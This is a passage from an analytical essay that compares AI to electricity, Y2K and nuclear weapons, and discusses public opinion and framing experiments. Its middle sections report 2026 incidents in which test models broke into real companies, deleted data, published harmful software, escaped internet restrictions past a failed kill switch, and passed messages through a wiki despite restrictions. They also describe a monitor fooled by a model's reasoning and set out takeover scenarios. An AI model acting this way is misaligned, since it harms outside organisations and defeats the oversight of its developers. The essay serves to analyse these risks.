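Slow adoption across the economy might not limit the danger if it arises inside the companies that build AI. A handful of them could automate all their research without visibly changing a Census figure that covers millions of firms. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in the joint statement that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, but they disagree with *AI 2027* about whether such rapid improvement is likely.

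Their claim that strong AGI needs a long exchange with the real world therefore matters for safety as well as economics. If it is right, slow adoption delays the dangerous capability itself and lets the public see weaker versions first. METR's findings don't refute this, because they mostly concern tasks with clear answers. But developers may not need wide adoption to get that real-world experience. The reader who asked about creative ideas also doubted that the need for real-world feedback would hold AI back, because sensors, deployed AI systems and records of what people do online already supply so much of it.

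The danger from inside AI laboratories looks limited for now. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That month, OpenAI had to shut down part of its training system after agents compromised its research infrastructure. According to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules.

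Slow adoption may even make matters worse when the danger comes from a few users. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Defenders in hospitals, water companies and local governments do have to wait. In the Census working paper, AI use was highest among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, where it reached 50 to 60%. This is one reason the joint statement supports spreading AI through the economy, though not as fast as possible.

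Adoption surveys are a good guide to how much time offices and factories will have to adapt, but a poor one to how much time there is to prepare for a catastrophe. Better evidence would have to come from the AI laboratories, which for now largely decide how much of it the public sees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

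## Whether harm from AI can be repaired after it happens

People learned how to wire houses and build theatres partly by making mistakes. Those who compare AI to electricity, fire codes or Y2K assume that its failures will also be small, frequent and visible enough to learn from. Those who compare it to nuclear weapons or pandemics assume that one failure may be too large to recover from. Several AI companies had accidents in 2026, which provide some evidence for testing both assumptions.

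Learning from accidents works under four conditions:

- The loss is bounded, so that enough people and institutions survive to make the repair.
- Someone detects the failure before it spreads or happens again.
- Investigators can find the cause well enough to remove it.
- People have time to change the rules or the equipment before a worse accident.

The Iroquois Theatre fire met all four conditions. Chicago survived it, people knew about it that day, they could see that exits had been locked, and the city closed its other theatres within days.

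The first condition, that accidents be recoverable, matters most because meeting the others can't make up for failing it. Suppose AI causes 100 serious accidents in one year, and people learn so well from them that the number halves every year afterwards. That makes about 200 accidents in all. If one accident in a million is unrecoverable, the chance of ever having one is about 0.02%. If one in a thousand is, the chance is about 18%, even with that rate of learning. Much of the disagreement is about what share of accidents would be unrecoverable, and whether that share grows as AI becomes more capable.

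### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a closed testing environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Hundreds of agents took part, trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One model downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Another published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed.

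Meta also revealed a case of a model reaching real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had got into three companies.

OpenAI stopped work twice. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Under a new rule it set then, monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

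About a month later, on 20 September, a research model got round the internet restrictions on a training run. It reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused its most capable models until 1 October. The main repair was to cut that training off from the internet entirely, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added in November that a central system could now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

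### The accidents against the four conditions

The losses so far have been far smaller than those in a city fire, but not all of them are fully reversible. A company can restore deleted records from a backup, but it can't easily be sure that nobody has kept a copy of its data. The losses were small partly because the models did not attempt anything larger. Anthropic found that its models never deviated from trying to solve the exercises it had set them. This is good news about those models, but it doesn't limit what a more capable system could do with the same access.

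Detection was poor. In August, while collecting records for the evaluators at METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. The company's first search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Each run in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so someone would have had plenty of time to step in if an alarm had worked. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch this sort of behaviour.

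Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and that fault is easy to fix. It is harder to explain why the models kept attacking real targets. In July the company called the incidents closer to operational failures and thought the models had mistaken the targets for part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that this view was too generous, because the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real and had been reckless in pursuit of the task. When researchers reran the worst case and made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, it kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

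Anthropic looked for the cause of this behaviour in its training and found no single one. It had seen no sign of anything so severe in its checks before release. In a re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The company is therefore making progress without fully understanding the problem. Nobody can yet limit recklessness in a language model the way engineers limit the heat in a wire.

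A separate incident suggests that disconnecting a model from the internet is not a complete solution. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. Customers also want agents that can use the internet, so models will eventually have to behave well while connected.

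Companies made most of their repairs within weeks, much less time than any electrical code took. But OpenAI's September escape came after its August repairs, and Anthropic says monitoring gets harder as models advance. The pauses are encouraging because they show that a company can stop, but they were short and voluntary, and OpenAI made the second one only after another escape.

### Early accidents or late warnings

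Many security specialists attribute these incidents to ordinary negligence. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos said the Hugging Face breach was more about containment than about the attacker, and drew the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. On this reading, precautions that firms have known about for thirty years still determine what happens, and the AI companies had neglected them. The owners of the Iroquois Theatre had similarly ignored existing rules before the fire there.

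In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) largely agree that the incidents are a security problem, but they don't think old methods will be enough for more capable agents. They take the incidents as support for their view that AI's dangers will appear gradually. Rogue behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding it, and the public reacted fiercely even though the harm was relatively small. If that continues, society will get early warnings while the harm is still limited.

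They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers that arise during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. These are large concessions, because in these incidents the models reached outsiders before any customer or regulator was involved.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, takes the opposite view. He told an audience in Toronto in November that the past few months had brought "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) describes the scenario Christiano fears as the Hugging Face incident "on steroids". In that scenario, a swarm of agents would take control of the company that made it and copy itself outside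 the company.

Both sides expected accidents, so their occurrence hardly favours either. The seven-month delay and the failed kill switch suggest that the companies had less control than they thought. But the September escape was public within a week, and Anthropic published findings that embarrassed it. Neither would have happened if the companies had simply lost control or had wanted to hide that they had.

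### Electricity doesn't look for a way out

The obvious objection to learning about AI the way we learned about wiring is that electricity has no goals. A current follows physical laws and doesn't behave differently when someone inspects it. An AI agent with a task to finish can treat a barrier as a problem to solve. For example, some OpenAI agents used an old wiki to pass messages to each other even though the company had restricted such contact.

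An agent can also mislead the people and programs that check it, whether or not it means to, a problem that fuses and smoke alarms don't have. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

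AI can cause this kind of harm without hating people or wanting to be free. Real companies were hacked because AI pursued an ordinary task too single-mindedly. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

The best reply is that people have never relied on the good behaviour of what they control. Banks use audits, divided responsibilities and the threat of prosecution to manage employees, who have goals and can lie. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a safety engineering method that treats an organisation and its machines as one control structure and looks there for the cause of an accident. An investigator using it would ask who had checked the testing partner's set-up, who was supposed to receive an alarm, and who had the authority to stop the run.

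Kapoor and Narayanan want to strengthen this structure by making AI companies liable for what their agents do, setting standards for how the companies govern themselves, and paying for research on controlling agents. They expect an extra dollar spent there to achieve more than one spent on alignment. That seems right for the systems of 2026, since better control would have prevented most of the incidents.

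The reply depends on the people in the structure remaining a match for what they control. A bank can catch a dishonest clerk because it has plenty of auditors who are about as clever as the clerk. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the original essay, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor don't mean their division of labour between people and AI to apply to superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as usually conceived. Someone who thinks superintelligence is coherent, and possibly close, will find little reassurance in the bank example.

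### Christiano's warning

Christiano is one of those people. He used to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on three evenings from 9 November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he began by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he called his most important sentence. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible.

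He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He thinks many people would quite likely die. But a takeover would be unrecoverable even if nobody died, because no one would have the power to undo it.

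On a podcast the following week, Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence in that time at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His reasons bear on two of the conditions for learning. He doubts that the companies' methods of assessing risk are mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. He also thinks stopping partway would have serious drawbacks, because security is so weak that a rival could steal the models or the techniques behind them. A company that saw its system going wrong might then be unable to gain any time by stopping. He wants companies to halt work on better algorithms until they can protect what they have, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying "they should stop that right now".

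These numbers are one expert's judgment, not calculations. The argument about theft is more persuasive than the numbers because it holds even if takeover is much less likely.

The most direct answer came ten days before the lectures, in Steckler's *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026). Steckler agrees that agents escaping sandboxes and hacking companies are a serious concern, but doubts that they are precursors of rogue AI overthrowing governments by force. In the usual story, as Ajeya Cotra of METR had described it, companies hand more and more work to agents, a rogue swarm gains control of an AI company and of the systems it builds next, and governments and armies come to depend on those systems. Steckler thinks seizing hard power is much more difficult than such stories suggest.

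This objection is better than a list of failed prophecies because it concerns a specific step in the argument that people can examine. Armies adopt technology slowly, and they can decline to hand over their weapons. But the objection doesn't address the earlier steps, and Steckler accepts that poorly controlled military AI already poses large-scale threats well short of takeover. Steckler also argues that many remedies for those threats would reduce the risk of takeover, so the two camps could agree on many policies.

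Others dispute the dates. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), Gary Marcus, who testified alongside Altman in 2023, dismissed the idea of human extinction by 2030 but insisted that AI already does harm and carries many real risks. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50%. They agreed that the gap between their estimates was not huge and that even a 20% chance called for a serious plan.

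### What would count as evidence

Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks the main disputes about AI will stay open until it is too late to change course. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at about 50%, stresses that the figure is imprecise, and calls for a pause now. Irving is right that nobody can run the decisive experiment, but there is still a good deal of weaker evidence to collect.

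The case that harm from AI can be repaired would be stronger if incidents became rarer and milder while models became more capable. It would also be stronger if companies detected incidents within hours through their own alarms, if tests before release predicted what later went wrong, and if emergency stops worked in unannounced drills run by outsiders. METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents is a start, because the agreement gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and lets staff share confidential information.

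The case that control is failing would be stronger if a model hid what it had done, pursued something beyond its task, or went back to a behaviour that its developer thought it had removed. A serious escape from a properly isolated environment would be especially strong evidence, because a missing precaution could not explain it. OpenAI has decided to train its strongest models offline, so an escape under those conditions would be a fairer test of control than the summer's incidents were.

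Forecasts of timing offer a weaker check. Erdil gives an 80% chance that there will be no intelligence explosion before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives less than 50%. If none has happened by then, the odds favouring Erdil's view over Kokotajlo's should rise by a factor of at least 1.6. This modest shift would concern when such AI arrives rather than whether people could recover from losing control of it.

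## What the comparisons do to risk perception and policy preferences

People on both sides of the AI debate assume that calling AI the new electricity makes listeners worry less, and that calling it the new atom bomb makes them worry more and want stricter rules. An experiment could test this by telling one randomly chosen group that AI is like electricity, a second that it is like nuclear weapons and a third nothing, then asking all three how worried they are and which laws they support. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind for electricity, the printing press, Y2K or past technology panics. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with other messages about AI, from the metaphors people volunteer, and from opinion polls.

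### Experiments with similar messages

One fairly close test, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, dates from before ChatGPT. In a nationally representative survey, some participants read a text that presented AI as social progress, and others read one that presented it as a Pandora's box. They then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI. Those who read the progress text were more supportive of AI. Pictures, including some of menacing film robots, made no difference by themselves.

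People roughly associate electricity and printing with progress, and a Pandora's box can't be closed again. But neither text used a historical case, and a difference between the two groups doesn't show whether one text reassured people or the other alarmed them. Opinions were probably also easier to change when few people had used a chatbot.

A reassuring message can lower support for regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with a representative US sample of 2,142 people. Those who read a positive account of AI's effects on the environment became more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. Because the message was about the environment, the result is only weak evidence of how people would react to a comparison meant to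 calm fears of a catastrophe.

The FrameWorks Institute is an American non-profit that tests ways of talking about social issues. According to its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), some participants in its focus groups and interviews began by arguing that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. When researchers told them that AI is a computer process for finding patterns in data and has no consciousness, they seemed reassured and began to talk about AI as something people control. The institute recommends the message partly because of this effect, since it wants people to concentrate on how biased AI harms poor and minority communities.

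The message reassured people in the focus groups without addressing their worry, since a system doesn't need to be conscious to escape its operators' control. The models that broke into real companies in 2026 did so whether or not they were conscious. "AI is the new electricity" may reassure people in the same way, because it is true but has little to do with the danger. The evidence is thin, since the focus groups had only 36 participants.

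The institute also tested metaphors in interviews, comparing AI to an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a credit score and a rigged game, among other things. Its final advice keeps only two, that AI "amplifies" society's biases and that it "echoes" them. In survey experiments, the "amplifies" metaphor made people less inclined to think that AI is objective and accurate. The "echoes" metaphor improved their understanding that AI can cause harm, when the text also mentioned who holds power in society. So a metaphor can teach the point it was designed to make. However, when researchers test many messages and recommend the best, some of those will have done well by luck.

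### Whether one fear crowds out another

Critics of catastrophic comparisons often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim with 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were all American, and half of those in the second were British. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in content.

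The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Both shifts are small, about 6 or 7% of the scale's range. When participants in the third experiment used a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 points, but this estimate was too uncertain to rely on.

Worry about present harms mostly did not change. In the first experiment, the existential headlines even raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the second, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests the headlines distracted them from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, of which three or four would pass the usual significance test by chance if there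 were no real effects. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

People therefore don't seem to have a fixed amount of worry to divide among the dangers of AI. If reassurance works the same way, someone who hears about the panics over radio and comic books may stop fearing extinction but still want protection from losing a job. However, the finding is about individuals, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, points out that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Legislatures have limited time, so work on one danger could crowd out work on another even if people worry about both.

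Participants in all the groups rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A comparison with nuclear weapons may therefore make a catastrophe seem more possible but still be a poor way to get people to act.

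### A beast or a virus

Much of the belief that metaphors can change people's policy preferences goes back to a 2011 paper about crime by the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky. Participants read a short report about rising crime in an invented city, which described crime either as a beast preying on the city or as a virus infecting it. People who read the beast version were more likely to suggest catching and punishing criminals, by nearly 20 percentage points in the first experiment, while those who read the virus version leaned more towards social reform. Hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor when explaining their choice.

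Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments, published in 2014, that included versions of the report with no metaphor, and found no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied the next year with new experiments in which the effect reappeared. Researchers still cite the original result as evidence of what metaphors can do. If a single word could have that effect, comparing AI to a bomb or a light bulb might matter a great deal, but the result is a weak basis for predicting how an executive's remark about fire affects anyone's views on regulation.

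These studies also don't establish how long any effect lasts. Participants in the FrameWorks Institute's survey experiments had to keep a short message on the screen for at least 30 seconds and then answered questions. Neither FrameWorks nor Hoes and Gilardi report a follow-up. Outside an experiment, people hear a comparison in passing, forget most of it and soon hear a rival one.

A cheap, direct test of how these comparisons affect risk perception and policy preferences could adapt the design of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). In that study, people answered questions about AI, read a packet of the sort of material they might find online, and answered again. Some packets described AI in human terms and others did not. A new study could instead vary whether the packet compared AI to electricity, Y2K or the atomic bomb, add a group that read no comparison,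 and ask everyone again a month later.

### The comparisons people choose themselves

Few Americans seem to think of electricity, fire or printing when asked to describe AI. In twelve of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*From tools to thieves*, 2025) asked about 1,000 people a month for the best metaphor for how AI works. They sorted nearly 12,000 usable answers with software and then by hand, and found 20 common metaphors. The most frequent were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Others included an assistant, a genie, a child and a thief.

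Historical comparisons appeared mainly in a group that Cheng and colleagues call "future shaper", which made up 5% of the answers. One person called AI the new light bulb, and another called it the industrial revolution. A more pessimistic person likened AI to the arrival of smartphones and expected it to make everyone lazier, like a caveman who is given an object that makes fires and wheels and never gets the chance to learn for himself.

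This is partly because the question was about how AI *works*, while people who compare AI to electricity are usually talking about its effects on society. A question about what AI will do to the world might have produced many more light bulbs. An earlier survey by Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that people did bring up both social progress and Pandora's box when discussing AI. Those who followed technology news were more likely to mention each, so such ideas may come partly from the press.

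The metaphors people chose for AI were weakly correlated with their attitudes toward it. Age, sex, race, the date and how much people used AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness to adopt AI. The choice among 20 metaphors accounted for another three percentage points for trust and two for adoption. How warm, competent and human-like a person's wording made AI sound added six more points for trust and five for adoption. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and people who called it a brain or a god trusted it more. This was a survey, so a metaphor may have shaped someone's trust or simply expressed it.

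People who described AI as a god were more trusting than average, even though one of them called it the biggest threat to our existence apart from nuclear proliferation. Grand language, such as Pichai's remark that AI is more profound than fire, may impress some people and frighten others, and an average would hide both reactions.

Comparing AI to fire or electricity may raise expectations that a product can't meet. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) described an AI agent to people using metaphors that suggested more or less competence. The modest metaphors made people more willing to adopt the agent and cooperate with it, apparently because they forgave its mistakes more easily. An executive who wants people to use a chatbot might do better to compare it to a trainee than to electricity.

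### Looking for a trace in the polls

Andrew Ng has compared AI to electricity since 2017 and Sundar Pichai since 2018, and other executives have joined them. Recent polls show little sign that the comparison has reassured the public. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 American adults by the polling centre AP-NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives 63% for February. Worry has not faded as people have got used to AI. In June 2026, 52% told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier, a difference small enough to be chance.

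This doesn't prove that the reassuring comparisons failed, because nobody knows how worried people would have been without them, and the same executives were warning about extinction. Someone can also believe that AI is the new electricity and still say that it is arriving too fast. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own. The success of electrification would hardly comfort him, because many workers lost their trades in the process.

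Poll results also vary heavily with wording, sampling and timing, according to GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*. For example, Pew recorded 16% of people as not sure about the pace of AI, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll gave one of three answers. That may be why 27% told AP-NORC that the pace was about right and only 19% told Pew the same.

Party leaders may influence opinion on AI more than comparisons do. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. About four months earlier, YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) had reported a much smaller gap, 71% to 66%. By October President Trump had opposed slowing AI down, arguing that it would give China an advantage, and some Republicans may have followed him. But two polls by different organizations with different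 wording are weak evidence of a change.

Younger adults tend to be more hostile to AI than older adults, although Protzko and Schooler's survey suggests that people distrust what they did not grow up with, which would make the oldest adults the most hostile. Gallup (2026) finds that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024, and the rise over the past year was larger than in any other age group. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports that 53% of people under 30 expected AI's impact to be negative, compared with 32% of those 65 and over. Yet YouGov found that adults under 45 were somewhat more likely than older people to think the pace of AI was about right. Perhaps young people see more harm in AI but are more used to technology that changes quickly.

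These age groups also have different experiences of Y2K. The oldest people in the under-30 group were about three years old on 1 January 2000, so they know about the bug only from other people, often as a joke about a disaster that never came. The over-65s were at least in their late thirties. Many were working, and some helped fix the bug. No poll seems to have asked these age groups what they remember of Y2K or what they conclude from it. Older people may be calmer about AI because they learned to discount alarms when Y2K passed quietly, but many are also retired and have no job for AI to take.

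### From the comparison to the policy

In *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important as expert information*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) tested different ways of presenting AI to US state legislators and found that narratives were as persuasive as information from experts. Maas goes further in a catalogue for the Institute for Law & AI. He argues that metaphors and definitions can affect everything from how a technology develops to whether the laws about it work, and politicians use comparisons as if this were true.

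In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that the world faced a new industrial revolution, on a par with the invention of the steam engine, but that it would never happen if overregulation deterred people from taking risks. Three months later, Pope Leo XIV told his cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution, and that AI was bringing another, with new threats to human dignity, justice and labour. The same comparison supported Vance's concern for the people who build the technology and the pope's concern for the workers it affects.

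At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz preferred to compare AI to the internet. He praised the light regulation of the 1990s, contrasted it with Europe's approach, and promised a bill to let companies try out AI under relaxed rules. That October David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to win regulations that would suit it, and blamed the company for a frenzy of state laws. Sacks was making Andreessen's argument about bootleggers, but he didn't list past panics as Andreessen had.

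Nuclear comparisons have been just as flexible. In the early debate after ChatGPT, they mostly supported restraint. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Altman also named the agency as a precedent. Makrehchi draws a longer list of measures from the nuclear comparison, including incident reports, tracking of computing power, and safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use). Guterres was still citing nuclear arms control in September 2025, when he told the Security Council that countries had made rules for dangerous technologies before.

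Two months later, the White House used the same history to promote faster AI development. An executive order of November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science using the national laboratories' computers and data. The order compared the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, using the project that built the atom bomb as an example of what a determined government can achieve.

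| Comparison | What people use it to support | Example from 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Building data centres | Jensen Huang's speech in Taipei, May 2025 |
| Industrial Revolution | Light regulation | JD Vance's speech in Paris, February 2025 |
| Industrial Revolution | Protecting workers and human dignity | Pope Leo XIV's address to cardinals, May 2025 |
| Early internet | Light regulation and room for experiments | Ted Cruz at a Senate hearing, May 2025 |
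| Printing press | Open models and unrestricted access | Yann LeCun at a Paris trade fair, June 2026 |
| Technology panic | Resisting state AI laws | David Sacks's attack on Anthropic, October 2025 |
| Y2K | A coordinated national repair effort | Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, April 2026 |
| Electrical and fire codes | Standards, testing and insurance | Trout and colleagues' report, July 2026 |
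| Manhattan Project | A large government AI programme | The White House's Genesis Mission order, November 2025 |
| Nuclear arms control | International rules | António Guterres at the Security Council, September 2025 |

The same comparison can support different policies. It would be hard to show that any of these speakers reached a policy because of a comparison, and some clearly had the policy first. Vance would presumably have opposed heavy regulation even without the steam engine comparison. Politicians like him use comparisons mainly to explain their positions to other people, and the effect depends on whether those people accept the comparison.

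So far the American public doesn't seem to have accepted the White House's version. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults say it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many say the same about protecting workers. Only about half say this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Two thirds disapprove of how Trump is handling AI, but the Democrats have not gained much from this, since 39% of adults trust neither party to do a good job.
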